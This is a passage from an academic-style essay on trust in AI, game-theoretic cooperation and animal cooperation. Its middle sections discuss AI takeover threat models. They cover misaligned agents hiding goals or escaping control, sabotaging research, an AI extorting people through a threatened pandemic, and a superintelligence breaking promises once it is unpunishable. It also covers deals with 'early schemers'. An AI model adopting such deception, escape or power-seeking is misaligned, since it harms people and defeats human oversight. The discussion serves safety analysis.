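None of these writers needs the premise that only humans can be trustworthy. The network would work just as well if Oru ran the help desk. Asking about the network is also sensible for an online shop or a recommendation system, since customers usually worry about the company's conduct.

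The relational view is less useful when everyone in the network is honest and careful but the system still does something none of them wanted. The user then learns little about the system from knowing that its developers are trustworthy. She may rightly feel that nobody betrayed her, but she still needs to know whether she can leave the system in charge of her bank account.

### Systems that don't respond to trust

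The philosopher Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, takes up an obvious question for anyone who says that people shouldn't trust AI. If we can trust animals and institutions, which aren't human beings, why not AI systems? He answers by looking at what trust does for people:

1. Trust helps people cope with depending on others, because it gives a trustworthy person an extra reason to come through.
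2. It can do this only if the trusted party responds to being trusted.
3. Narrow AI systems, which do specific or limited tasks, do not respond to being trusted.
4. Therefore people should not apply trust or trustworthiness to them.

A trustworthy friend keeps your secret partly because you trusted her with it. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al points out that YouTube doesn't give better recommendations to people who trust it. Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve its directions either, but blaming a friend might change what she does next time.

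Institutions and animals are also trustworthy only if they respond to trust. A hospital that delivers perfect care is not trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to the trust patients place in them. A dog that only performs on command, like a talking parrot, is not trustworthy either.

So Al rejects the human-only premise, and a real dog can take Oru's place. He disagrees with Ryan and with Karen Jones, whose work he builds on but who thinks dogs can't understand that someone is counting on them. Al requires less than Jones does, though it isn't clear how much less. A dog that behaves well around a relaxed owner might be responding to the owner's trust, or just to a calm voice.

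The best reply to Al is that his premise about responsiveness holds only for some products. A map application takes in a destination and nothing about the driver's hopes. But someone using a chatbot can type that she is counting on it to get a dosage right, and those words become part of its input and may well affect its answer.

This alone would not make the chatbot trustworthy, because a parrot also responds to words. To exclude parrots, Al must distinguish between reacting to an expression of trust and treating a person's dependence as a reason to act. One sign that a system does the latter would be that it takes more care when someone actually depends on it, whether or not she mentions trust, and continues to do so when it would benefit from being careless. Finding out whether any AI system behaves like this requires experiments, not examples about navigation software.

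### Generative AI as an informant

Chatbots are the subject of Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He asks whether people can trust generative AI, the kind that produces text or images after training on large amounts of human work, as a source of information. People can trust an informant as they trust a person, or as they trust a parachute. Pritchard argues that generative AI deserves neither kind of trust. His argument about personal trust is:

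1. An informant deserves personal trust only if it presents information that it believes to be true.
2. Nothing can believe information that it doesn't understand.
3. Generative AI mimics human thought without understanding what it produces.
4. Therefore generative AI is not the kind of thing that can deserve personal trust.

To argue that trustworthiness requires belief, Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job, but doesn't believe it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. Still, a pupil who gave up the creationism of his upbringing because of her lessons would probably feel betrayed if he found out that she didn't believe them. Pritchard thinks a chatbot is even further from trustworthiness than the teacher, because it can't believe or disbelieve anything.

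Oru would qualify if she believed what she said, so Pritchard doesn't need the human-only premise. But some of his evidence would count against Oru too. He mentions two images that look identical to a person, but an AI system describes one correctly and gets the other completely wrong. He concludes that the system isn't seeing what is in the images, and that its answers come from processes completely different from human ones. An alien's mind would probably also work differently from ours and make mistakes that no human would make, but this wouldn't show that she understood nothing. Anyone who treats unfamiliar errors as enough to rule out understanding is favoring humans without saying so.

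Pritchard's argument is stronger when he appeals to how these systems learn, which is by imitating what people say. People still disagree about whether something can come to understand language this way. He thinks there is a general consensus that generative AI lacks understanding, but acknowledges some dissent.

His other argument is about the kind of trust people place in objects, and it would work even if nobody knew what understanding was:

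1. An object is trustworthy only if the outcome people rely on it for is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
2. Generative AI could easily give a false answer, even when it gives a true one.
3. Therefore generative AI is not trustworthy as a source of information, even if it is reliable.

Safety in this sense differs from a high success rate. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it very nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard calls it reliable but not safe, and says nobody should trust it. He uses a lottery to make the same point about knowledge. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it has lost. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper takes care not to print a wrong result.

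Pritchard thinks generative AI is unsafe because it is indifferent to truth. It sometimes invents facts, and even sources, then usually withdraws them as soon as a user objects. An expert who was confused or lying would be more likely to defend the mistake. But a pocket calculator is also indifferent to truth, and its answers are extremely safe, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. The argument must therefore depend on how easily a particular system gets a particular kind of question wrong, which can vary a lot. Pritchard accepts that developers might solve the problem, and that AI would then deserve at least the trust people place in objects.

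A good parachute meets the standard in this argument, so the standard is not specific to humans. It also has little to do with moral trustworthiness. For example, a loyal friend with a terrible memory is an unreliable source of information, even though she may never have broken a promise.

Pritchard argues that people can still gain knowledge from a chatbot if they check its answers against independent evidence. Checking may be hard, however. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

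### Reliability without moral trustworthiness

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with the critics that AI is not morally trustworthy but argue it doesn't need to be. In their view, a morally trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. To do this, the agent must either feel the pull of a norm or understand it as a norm, not merely follow rules.

Of these writers, Dorsch and Deroy come closest to the human-only premise. They say it is widely believed that only humans can represent norms as norms, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Oru would qualify if she had the same ability, and they accept that AI might acquire it. They also allow that animals can be guided by norms through emotion. They doubt that current AI has emotions because they think emotion requires a body that regulates itself to stay alive, but many animals have such bodies.

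Their argument that moral trustworthiness isn't needed uses the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff handle reports of mistreatment. The tool scores each report. If the score is above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. The score tends to rise with the number of reports, which can be misleading when parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other.

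The screener needs to know when to follow the score and when to ignore it. Dorsch and Deroy ask what would happen if a morally perfect person replaced the tool. The screener couldn't tell from her goodness whether her estimate was accurate in this case, and would still need information about how reliable the estimates are.

They suggest that systems should give users reliability scores, such as the F1 score. This combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) with recall (the share of real cases that the system flagged):

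F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a tool flags 100 reports as serious and 80 of them are, but there were 160 serious reports in total. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 score is about 0.62. A screener who knows the recall can see that the tool missed half of the serious reports, so a low score doesn't prove that a child is safe.

This partly answers Pritchard. A user who knows where a system tends to fail is no longer simply trusting it, and can look for other evidence. But an F1 score summarises performance over many cases, while Pritchard is concerned with how easily a particular answer could have been wrong. To address that concern, the system would also have to indicate how uncertain each answer is.

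Dorsch and Deroy limit their proposal to systems trained on data with known correct answers. They explain why with an example. If you ask your partner to cut your hair for the first time, you have no record of their haircuts to consult, but you may still go ahead because you know they care how you would feel about a careless job. Moral trustworthiness is therefore most useful when someone takes on a new task and nobody knows how reliable they are at it.

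### Agents that make undertakings

Many of these arguments are about systems that can't commit to doing anything. Ryan and Al both discuss only narrow AI, and Ryan sets aside more general systems as speculative. An AI agent, however, works towards a goal over many steps, often using other software. It may tell a customer that it will cancel her hotel booking if the flight price goes above 300 euros, and she may then go to bed without checking.

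Al's argument transfers least well, because an agent can record what the customer expects and change its plan in response. An agent that does so only when she is likely to check is still no better than the sexist employer, but that is an objection to its motive rather than its ability to respond.

Ryan's argument applies better to agents, because planning a trip doesn't require feelings or by itself make anyone a fit target for blame. Tavani's excuse for the robot chauffeur is harder to apply. The chauffeur had one rule about protecting its passengers and no choice about following it, whereas an agent may compare several ways of acting, including some its developers didn't foresee.

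Pritchard suspects that agents will have the same problem as chatbots, since people usually describe agents as an extension of generative AI. He is writing about information, but his point about understanding would also apply to promises. If an agent says "I will cancel the booking" without understanding it, the agent hasn't made a promise, even if the customer thinks it has. His argument about safety may be easier to answer, because an agent can look up the booking after cancelling it and correct a mistake.

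Simion and Kelp might be able to explain an agent's commitments without settling what the agent understands. They already hold that the practice of telling people things has the function of giving them knowledge. If promising also has a function, perhaps to let people plan around what others will do, an agent that takes part in the practice could acquire an obligation to do what it said. This would still be an obligation to function properly, and it isn't clear that the agent would owe it to the customer.

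The proposal from Dorsch and Deroy faces the opposite problem from Al's. It works well for a tool that scores thousands of similar reports, but less well for an agent that may take on a job nobody has given it before. Even a long record of completed bookings wouldn't show that the agent can be relied on if it had never had anything to gain by letting a customer down.

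## When incentives are enough to sustain cooperation

An AI agent that has nothing to gain by letting customers down may serve them well for years, whatever its motives. Much of human commerce works this way too. Game theorists have worked out fairly exactly when self-interest is enough to keep two parties honest, and their results apply to companies and computer programs as well as to people.

### A sale between strangers

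The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a sale that no court will enforce:

| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3 each | Buyer 0, seller 5 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer 5, seller 0 | 1 each |

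If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by keeping her money and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, she gets 1 by keeping her money and 0 by paying. So she keeps her money in either case, the seller reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call the four payoffs T (the temptation to cheat, 5), R (the reward for cooperating, 3), P (the punishment when both cheat, 1), and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

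Now suppose the same two people trade every week, with no fixed end. Each performs until the other cheats, then never performs again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's. It is low if the player is impatient or if the relationship may soon end.

An honest player gets 3 every week, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 this week and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

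3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. With any payoffs of this kind, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.2, honesty is worth only 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

Permanent retaliation is a risky rule, since one misunderstanding ends the trade for good. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gentler rule called Tit for Tat, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever the other player did last. It does well against a wide variety of opponents, but its forgiveness makes it a weaker deterrent. A player who cheats once and then accepts a week of punishment gets 5 and then 0, where honesty would have brought 3 and then 3. To be deterred, the player must value next week's payoff at least two thirds as much as this week's. A few lines of code can implement either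 rule, so neither requires liking the other player or feeling ashamed of cheating.

### Reputation, other partners and courts

Two people who will never meet again can still have a reason to be honest if others may learn how they behaved. Suppose the buyer deals with a different seller every week, and each seller has a chance *q* of knowing whether she has cheated before. Sellers deliver unless they know she has cheated. If she cheats, she gets 1 from a seller who knows her record and 5 from one who doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. She gets 3 if she is honest, so she does at least as well by being honest when *q* is at least 0.5. The threshold is the same as before because strangers who know her record now punish her cheating, as a single partner did by retaliating.

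The biologist Martin Nowak's condition for reputation covers a simpler case, in which one person pays a cost *c* to give another a benefit *b*. If everyone helps unless they know that the other person refuses to, a helper gets *b* − *c* on average. Someone who never helps gets *b*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the other person knows their record. Helping does better when *q* > *c*/*b*. If a lift to the airport costs the driver 2 and is worth 10 to the passenger, that chance has to be more than a fifth.

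An injured partner can also just leave. How much this hurts the cheat depends on what else he can get. Let X be his weekly payoff after he has cheated, whatever the reason for it. Putting X in place of P in the condition gives these thresholds:

| Cheat's later weekly payoff (X) | Smallest weight on the future that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 |

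The freedom to leave deters cheating only when good partners are hard to replace. A cheat who never finds another partner gets 0, which even a fairly impatient trader would avoid. But if he can find a new victim every week, he gets 5 each time and has no reason to stop.

Courts can make a single exchange safe even if the parties will never deal with each other again. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the sale with an enforceable contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 2 instead of 5, because the seller sues her. Paying gives her 3, so she pays. Most legal systems already let corporations make such contracts, and Salib and Goldstein use this as a precedent for goal-seeking parties that aren't human.

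### Programs that read each other's code

Standard theory predicts that both players in a prisoner's dilemma will cheat if no court can punish them, they have no reputation to protect and they won't play again. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an exception in 2014. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, the researchers wrote programs that could read each other's source code before playing the game once. One program, FairBot, cooperates with another if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

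Against a program that always cheats, FairBot finds no such proof, so it cheats too. When two FairBots play each other, each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent circularity. The theorem is roughly that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

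If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, and the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both FairBots cooperate. Both therefore cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

This cooperation depends on an incentive, though it might look like strong cooperation because FairBot gets no later reward. A program written to cheat FairBot would lose FairBot's cooperation, because FairBot could not prove that the program would cooperate. The role of incentives is clearer with PrudentBot, another of the institute's programs, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", which it exploits.

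People can't use this method to make a deal with a young AI. They would have to read its parameters, work out what kind of superintelligence it would become, and predict what that superintelligence would decide. The AI could offer them tools for this, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people wouldn't know whether the tools worked. A weak AI might be wrong about its own future, and a very clever one could probably fool people.

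### When cheating pays

Suppose both traders know that week ten is their last. Nobody can punish cheating in week ten, so both will cheat then, whatever has happened before. This means cheating in week nine can't be punished either, so both cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. It doesn't apply if the traders never know which week will be their last. If there is always at least an even chance of another week, traders who don't otherwise discount the future still have enough reason to be honest.

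Cheating can also go unnoticed. If the seller sends shoddy goods and the buyer finds out with probability *q*, he gains 2 this week and risks losing 2 in every later week. Honesty pays when

2 ≤ *q* × 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

The threshold is 0.5 if the buyer always finds out, 0.8 if she finds out one time in four, and about 0.95 if she finds out one time in twenty. A customer who goes to bed while an AI agent watches the price of her flight is therefore in a weak position, unless she can check afterwards what it did.

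The threat of retaliation can also stop working when one partner becomes much stronger. Suppose the buyer becomes so powerful that she can seize some of the goods even after she stops paying and the seller stops delivering. If that brings her 2 a week instead of 1, the table above gives a threshold of 0.67, and at 2.5 it is 0.8. Once she can take 3 or more, she does better by not paying, however patient she is. If she can take everything, she gets 5 a week by force and 3 by paying. At a weight of 0.9, her weighted totals are 50 by force and 30 by paying.

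The seller can't learn much from how the buyer behaved before she became powerful, because when she was weak she had a reason to pay every week whether or not she cared about keeping her word. If he sees that she will soon be strong enough to rob him, he knows roughly when she will stop paying, and may stop trading with her now.

Yudkowsky and Soares interpret some of colonial history this way. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company offered to back Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, as the region's ruler. Soon afterwards, the company itself was effectively ruling Bengal. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters, so the calculation predicts what someone who cares only about the payoffs will do, not what every powerful human will do.

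### Would legal rights make AIs peaceful?

Some writers conclude that people should give AIs better incentives while both sides still have something to lose. Matthew Barnett argues for this in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a December 2024 online post. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. If owners can shut down or modify these agents at will, agents with unwelcome goals have a strong reason to hide those goals or escape, and tighter control encourages them to get better at deception. Barnett would give such agents legal rights, including the right to own property and make contracts, so they could pursue their goals openly.

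Barnett's example, in the discussion below the post, is an AI with roughly human abilities that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals or commits fraud, someone may deactivate it, and then it can't make any. If it can own property, it can buy or manufacture paperclips instead. Barnett accepts that this wouldn't stop an AI that wanted to steal for the sake of stealing, but he thinks such goals are rare. He also thinks AIs can have rights and still be subject to some controls.

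A critic in the same discussion objects that the law must forbid some things, and an AI that wants one of them will look for a sneaky way to get it. The critic compares legalising what AIs want in order to reduce deception to giving burglars our money so that they don't have to sneak in at night.

Barnett replies that people also want different things and mostly live in peace. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because their aims differ. Goldstein explains the model behind this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Two parties, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. A's expected payoff from war is therefore *p*(1 − *d*), and B's is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

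If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is always *d* wide, where *d* is the share that war destroys, because a bargain saves that share.

The critic answers that such a bargain may just be extortion. Suppose an AI would double its wealth, on average, if the people it had a contract with fell ill and died. It decides to release a pandemic despite a 40% chance of getting caught. Fearon's alternative is for the AI to demand the money in return for not doing so, which would be better for everyone than a pandemic. But an AI that could profit from a secret attack may not be able to threaten one openly, and if people paid, they could face a much larger demand minutes later.

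The model's numbers support the critic. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, people can expect only 0.8% of the original resources from fighting, so they would rationally accept a settlement that gives them slightly more. The model gives reasons to expect peace, but it doesn't guarantee acceptable terms. Barnett's argument is more convincing when, as in his example, other people and institutions are still strong enough to punish an AI for extortion.

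Goldstein doubts that even peace is likely. Bargaining fails when the sides disagree about who would win, and AI capabilities are hard to measure. People may also be overconfident, because many will find it hard to imagine an AI as anything but a docile servant. Bargaining also fails when one side can't trust the other to keep an agreement, which is a particular danger if AIs are quickly becoming more powerful.

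To see why, suppose people and an AI bargain over resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round decides who gets the resources in both rounds and destroys a fifth of them. The AI's chance of winning is 10% now but will be 90% in the second round. If people attack now, they can expect 0.72 in each round, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 0.72 from a war in the second round, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first round, they would get only 1.28 in total. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.8 in each round, but once the AI was strong, it would have no reason to keep the deal. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow.

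### Peace through small contracts

Salib and Goldstein model the same conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of the sale multiplied by a thousand. People can attack by shutting down, retraining or taking total control of an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering people. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that both sides will attack under current law.

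Repetition doesn't solve this problem as it did for the weekly traders, because a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack wouldn't solve it either, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a case. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, since it already expects its owners to shut it down.

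Salib and Goldstein also consider a law that protects AIs only from the worst treatment, such as deletion, but still lets people make an AI work for them. In their example, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys, and people get 3,500. But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, because people would gain by taking it away.

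Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each such deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. They argue that the gains from many such deals would eventually be worth far more than anything either side could seize. In the sale, each trader gained 2 by trading, so a thousand such deals would make up for the extra 2,000 that a surprise attack brings.

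In this simple calculation, a side that expects an attack still has an incentive to attack, because it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Trade can make peace the better choice for each side when that side expects the other to stay peaceful, but fear could still start a war that neither wanted. Salib and Goldstein see their proposal as a foundation for other laws and don't claim that it removes all risk. It could support such laws because the threat of a fine might deter an AI that has property to lose.

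The proposal covers AIs of moderate power, within a wide range around human level, that would find all-out conflict risky. Trade could remain worthwhile even with AIs that were better than people at everything. If an AI could do a clerk's work in a minute but earn far more by spending that minute on something else, it would do better to pay the clerk. But Salib and Goldstein accept that some AIs might be able to reliably overpower humanity, and might neither need anything from people nor risk anything by attacking them.

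### A partner that nobody can punish or check

Yudkowsky and Soares have those AIs in mind when they say people shouldn't make deals with a future superintelligence. In one of their scenarios, a laboratory has an AI that is still weak enough to control. A reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy this AI too. The laboratory could let its own AI grow into a superintelligence first, in return for a promise to look after humanity. Both would benefit if the AI kept the promise.

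Yudkowsky and Soares think incentives wouldn't make a superintelligence keep its word, because nobody could punish it for failing to. It would be in the same position as the buyer who can take everything.

The AI might reply that it can bind itself now in a way that will still hold when it is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the sake of argument that this may be true, but an AI that was lying or mistaken about itself would tell the laboratory the same thing. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is at least 80%. But if the salesmen can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, so their honesty with mechanics gives you no reason to buy.

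Better methods for reading an AI's parameters would weaken the argument about verification. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a deal could work if people understood AIs well enough to release only those that would keep it. The argument from power doesn't depend on whether people can read the parameters, but it assumes that the superintelligence doesn't value keeping its word and would gain little by leaving people with anything.

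The economist Henry Thompson disputes the second assumption in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), using ideas that economists have applied to explain restraint in powerful rulers. One is that a ruler with a stake in everything his subjects produce would lose by ruining them. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can stops short of taking everything, under what he calls "surprisingly weak conditions".

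But this kind of restraint would protect people only if they produced more for the superintelligence than it could get by using their land and energy in some other way. Even then, the superintelligence would leave them only as much as suited it, and it would not have promised them anything.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Incentives may work better with AIs that can't yet take over. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and a co-author, 2025) suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI with a good chance of seizing power would probably refuse, but one that was conspiring against its developers with little hope of success might have no better option.

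The barriers to such a deal depend on what people want from the AI. If an AI shows its developers where it sabotaged their research, they may be able to check the evidence the same day. But if it promises never to seize power, they can't find out whether it will keep that promise before it is too late to stop it. It is also unclear who would be making the promise, since copies of the same model may behave differently when they receive different instructions.

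The AI would have reasons to be suspicious too. Its developers can train false beliefs into it or make a fake offer to test it. If it has no property rights, anyone could take its payment back, and a company can't promise a share of future resources that governments will control. Paying the AI immediately, in a form nobody can take back, would reduce some of these problems.

People have already given AIs some reason to doubt people's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and that some people treated these false promises as an ordinary technique. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this, although they think ChatGPT probably isn't sentient. They think people should deal fairly with anything they can make an agreement with.

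### Cooperation without moral trustworthiness

Even if every barrier to trade with AIs disappeared, an AI that cooperated only because of incentives would be like a debtor who repays because he fears being sued. It might deliver every vaccine on time, but only as long as it wanted the next contract.

A morally trustworthy trader has a reason to keep her side of the deal beyond the payoffs in the sale. Cheating gains her 2 when the other side keeps theirs. If keeping her word is worth more than 2 to her, she will keep the deal in the last week, when nobody is watching, and when she is strong enough to take the goods without paying. Game theory can describe her as easily as a selfish trader, but only observation can show whether any creature besides humans is like her.

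## Cooperation and trust in other animals

An animal that did its share even when it could gain by cheating would be a counterexample to the human-only premise. But researchers would have trouble recognising one. They can tell two people that they will play a single anonymous round and never meet, but they can't tell a chimpanzee that, and most of the animals they study live together. An animal that helps another may be helping a relative, expecting help in return, or giving away something it had no use for. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before the help counts as strong cooperation.

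### Vampire bats and their roostmates

Common vampire bats live on blood. On most nights a bat gets either a large meal or nothing, and a well-fed bat will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate. Textbooks long used this as an example of reciprocity. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) defines reciprocity as helping partners who help back and withholding help from those who don't. Reciprocity in this sense is only weak cooperation, since each bat gains by keeping up the exchange, but it is still hard to demonstrate.

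In the wild, family ties could explain most of the sharing. Wilkinson watched bats in Costa Rica from 1978 to 1983 and recorded 110 feedings. Mothers feeding their pups accounted for 70% of them, and 95% of the sharing was between close relatives.

In *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), Carter and Wilkinson kept relatives and non-relatives together in captivity to separate the effects of kinship and past help. Over two years, they let one of 20 bats at a time go hungry, then returned it to the others. Bats shared food on 48 of the 52 days. How much one bat had received from another was the best predictor of how much it gave, and was 8.5 times more important than relatedness. Of the pairs that shared, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship. Donors started more of the feedings than the hungry bats did, so pestering alone doesn't explain the sharing.

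However, the bats did not trade meal for meal. A bat's most recent donation only weakly predicted what it got back (a correlation of 0.28), and the balance between giving and receiving was clearest over long periods. Two bats that just liked each other would produce the same pattern. Carter and Wilkinson say the missing experiment is to prevent one partner from giving food and see whether the other then gives less.

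For *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama, introduced strangers to each other, and ran 638 fasting trials over 15 months. The bats groomed many new partners but fed few of them. In pairs that went on to share food, one bat groomed the other more and more until the other first fed it, and then the grooming levelled off. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, whereas about five would be expected by chance.

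Carter and colleagues interpret this as raising the stakes, which means testing a partner with small favours before risking a large one. The main rival explanation, that bats groom and feed whoever is near, probably can't explain the link between grooming and food. Carter and colleagues found that the link was stronger in small cages, where every bat was about equally close to every other. Proximity does matter, though. *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* found that strangers shut up together for a week groomed each other more for the next nine weeks.

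The primatologist Frans de Waal said in Scientific American's *Blood Ties* that the bats' reciprocity "ultimately rests on trust that is built up over time". That may be right, but a bat that invests in good partners also eats better as a result. Bats also help less when helping seems more dangerous. *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk* (Carter, Wilkinson and Page, 2017) describes an experiment in which the hungry bat was in a lit cage on the floor, so donors had to leave the safety of the dark to feed it. The donors gave less food, less often, and favoured their relatives more.

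### Cleaner fish with an audience

A cleaner wrasse can cheat its client, the larger fish whose parasites it eats, by biting off some of the client's mucus. The client jolts when bitten and often swims away.

Ana Pinto and her colleagues (2011) tested whether cleaner fish behave better when other clients can see them. Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaners perform better in front of an audience* describes how they placed a second client in a shelter near the cleaner in half of the trials and left the shelter empty in the rest. They filmed each trial for ten minutes and counted the first client's jolts, which were fewer when the second client was there. The University of Queensland's *One bite can destroy reputation* (2011) reports that fish that had watched a cleaner bite its client avoided that cleaner.

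This is close to Nowak's model of reputation, in which helping benefits the helper if enough others know its record. But a cleaner need not know that it has a reputation. It may only have learned that biting in front of other fish leads to fewer meals. Scientific American's *Good cleaners* notes that the fish changed their behaviour at once, without practice in the laboratory, but they came from the wild and could have learned to do this there.

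Some cleaner fish exploit their audience. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes individuals that stroke a small client, which attracts a bystander, and then bite the bystander. It also reports that cleaners from reefs with many fish of many species, where a good reputation is presumably worth more, generally behave better when watched. A cleaner fish is therefore like the Nora who feeds Sam's cat for fear of gossip, in that it serves its client well while someone is watching.

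### Chimpanzees choosing whom to trust

Chimpanzees can tell a good partner from a bad one. Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello (2006) gave them a food tray that moved only if two animals pulled on a rope together, and let them open a door to bring in a partner. Tomasello (2022) recounts in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that they fetched a partner when they needed one, and chose the more effective of two based on past experience. This shows that they relied on their partners, but not necessarily that they trusted them, since people also choose tools by how well they have worked. In another experiment, chimpanzees who could get the same food alone or with a partner chose each option equally often, whereas children preferred to work together.

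Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2015), in *Chimpanzees trust conspecifics to engage in low-cost reciprocity*, came closer to measuring trust by adapting the trust game. One chimpanzee could take a small, safe reward or send a larger one to a partner. The partner could eat part of it and send back another part, which the partner couldn't reach herself. In three studies, Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees trusted their partners without training, and trusted them more or less depending on how they behaved. They concluded that trust of this kind is not unique to humans.

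Engelmann and Herrmann then asked in 2016 whether chimpanzees trust their friends more. They observed 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Kenya and had each play a game with a friend and with a non-friend. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chimps form friendships based on trust* explains that the researchers identified friends by who groomed and ate together. In the game, a chimpanzee could pull one rope for immediate but dull food, or a riskier rope that sent apples and bananas to the partner. They pulled the riskier rope more often when playing with friends.

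Greater reliability does not explain why the chimpanzees trusted their friends more. According to The Wire, friends and non-friends both returned food in about 70% of trials. In *Chimpanzees trust their friends*, Engelmann attributes the difference in trust to long-term emotional bonds instead of recent favours. So chimpanzees have, or at least act as if they have, something like the confidence in another's goodwill that Baier describes.

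The experiments show much less about trustworthiness. A human responder in the trust game gives up money to repay the sender, but the chimpanzee lost nothing by sending back food she couldn't eat, so even a chimpanzee indifferent to her partner would have had no reason to keep it.

A different experiment made the response costly. In a study by Schmelz and colleagues that *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes, one chimpanzee could take food for herself or let a second chimpanzee decide what each would get. The second could then feed only herself or feed both of them. She was more likely to feed both if the first had passed up the safe meal, even in trials where this generosity cost her some food. (The experimenters had rigged the game so that the first chimpanzee only seemed to be taking a risk.)

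This is the closest animal parallel to the responder who repays a stranger's trust, and it is fairly close. It is not clear evidence of strong cooperation, because the two chimpanzees were not anonymous strangers and generosity may have been an investment in the relationship. A follow-up fits that explanation, since chimpanzees did not give food to others they had seen help a third party, which they might have done if they were rewarding good behaviour in general. However, genuine gratitude towards one's own helper would produce the same result.

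### Cooperation in groups

Chimpanzees in the wild can steal from each other, which experiments with two animals in separate cages don't allow. Malini Suchak and her colleagues (2016) gave a captive group of 11 adults an apparatus that two or three of them had to pull together to get food. Others could push in or take the food. The group still performed 3,565 cooperative acts, and cooperation was at least five times as common as competition. Victims of theft protested, dominant chimpanzees sometimes intervened against freeloaders, and good partners sought each other out.

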